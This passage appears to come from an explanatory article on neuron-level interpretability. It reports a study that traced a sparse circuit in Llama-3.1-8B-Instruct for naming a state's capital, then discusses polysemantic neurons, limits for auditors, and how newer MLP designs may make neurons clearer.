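They then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with large contributions. Using Transluce's automatic descriptions, they picked 23 and sorted them into groups, such as neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. They also tested one of the capital neurons on 50 questions of this kind, and in most of them changing its activation was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

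This is a much better result for single neurons than that of the audit of GPT-4's explanations, in which neurons chosen by their descriptions usually influenced the model no more than random ones. The difference may be because Arora and colleagues first found neurons that affected the answer and only then read their descriptions.

The neurons in a small circuit can still have several meanings, though. A neuron that responds both to Texas and to something unrelated, such as cooking, will look clear in a set of questions about state capitals because its other meaning never comes up. Sparse circuits are therefore consistent with the low explanation scores for ordinary neurons. They are useful for investigating a particular behaviour, but less useful to an auditor who wants to know everything a neuron might do.

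The researchers also chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions were meaningful, and left out the other 234. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Arora and colleagues think that neurons may become more useful as designs change. Many newer models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of values together, or send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Developers adopted these designs to improve performance, but the designs may also make activations sparser. If so, the largest current models could have clearer neurons than the trend in older models suggests. The evidence on size so far is limited to Gemma 2, whose 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions both supported the conclusions from Llama.
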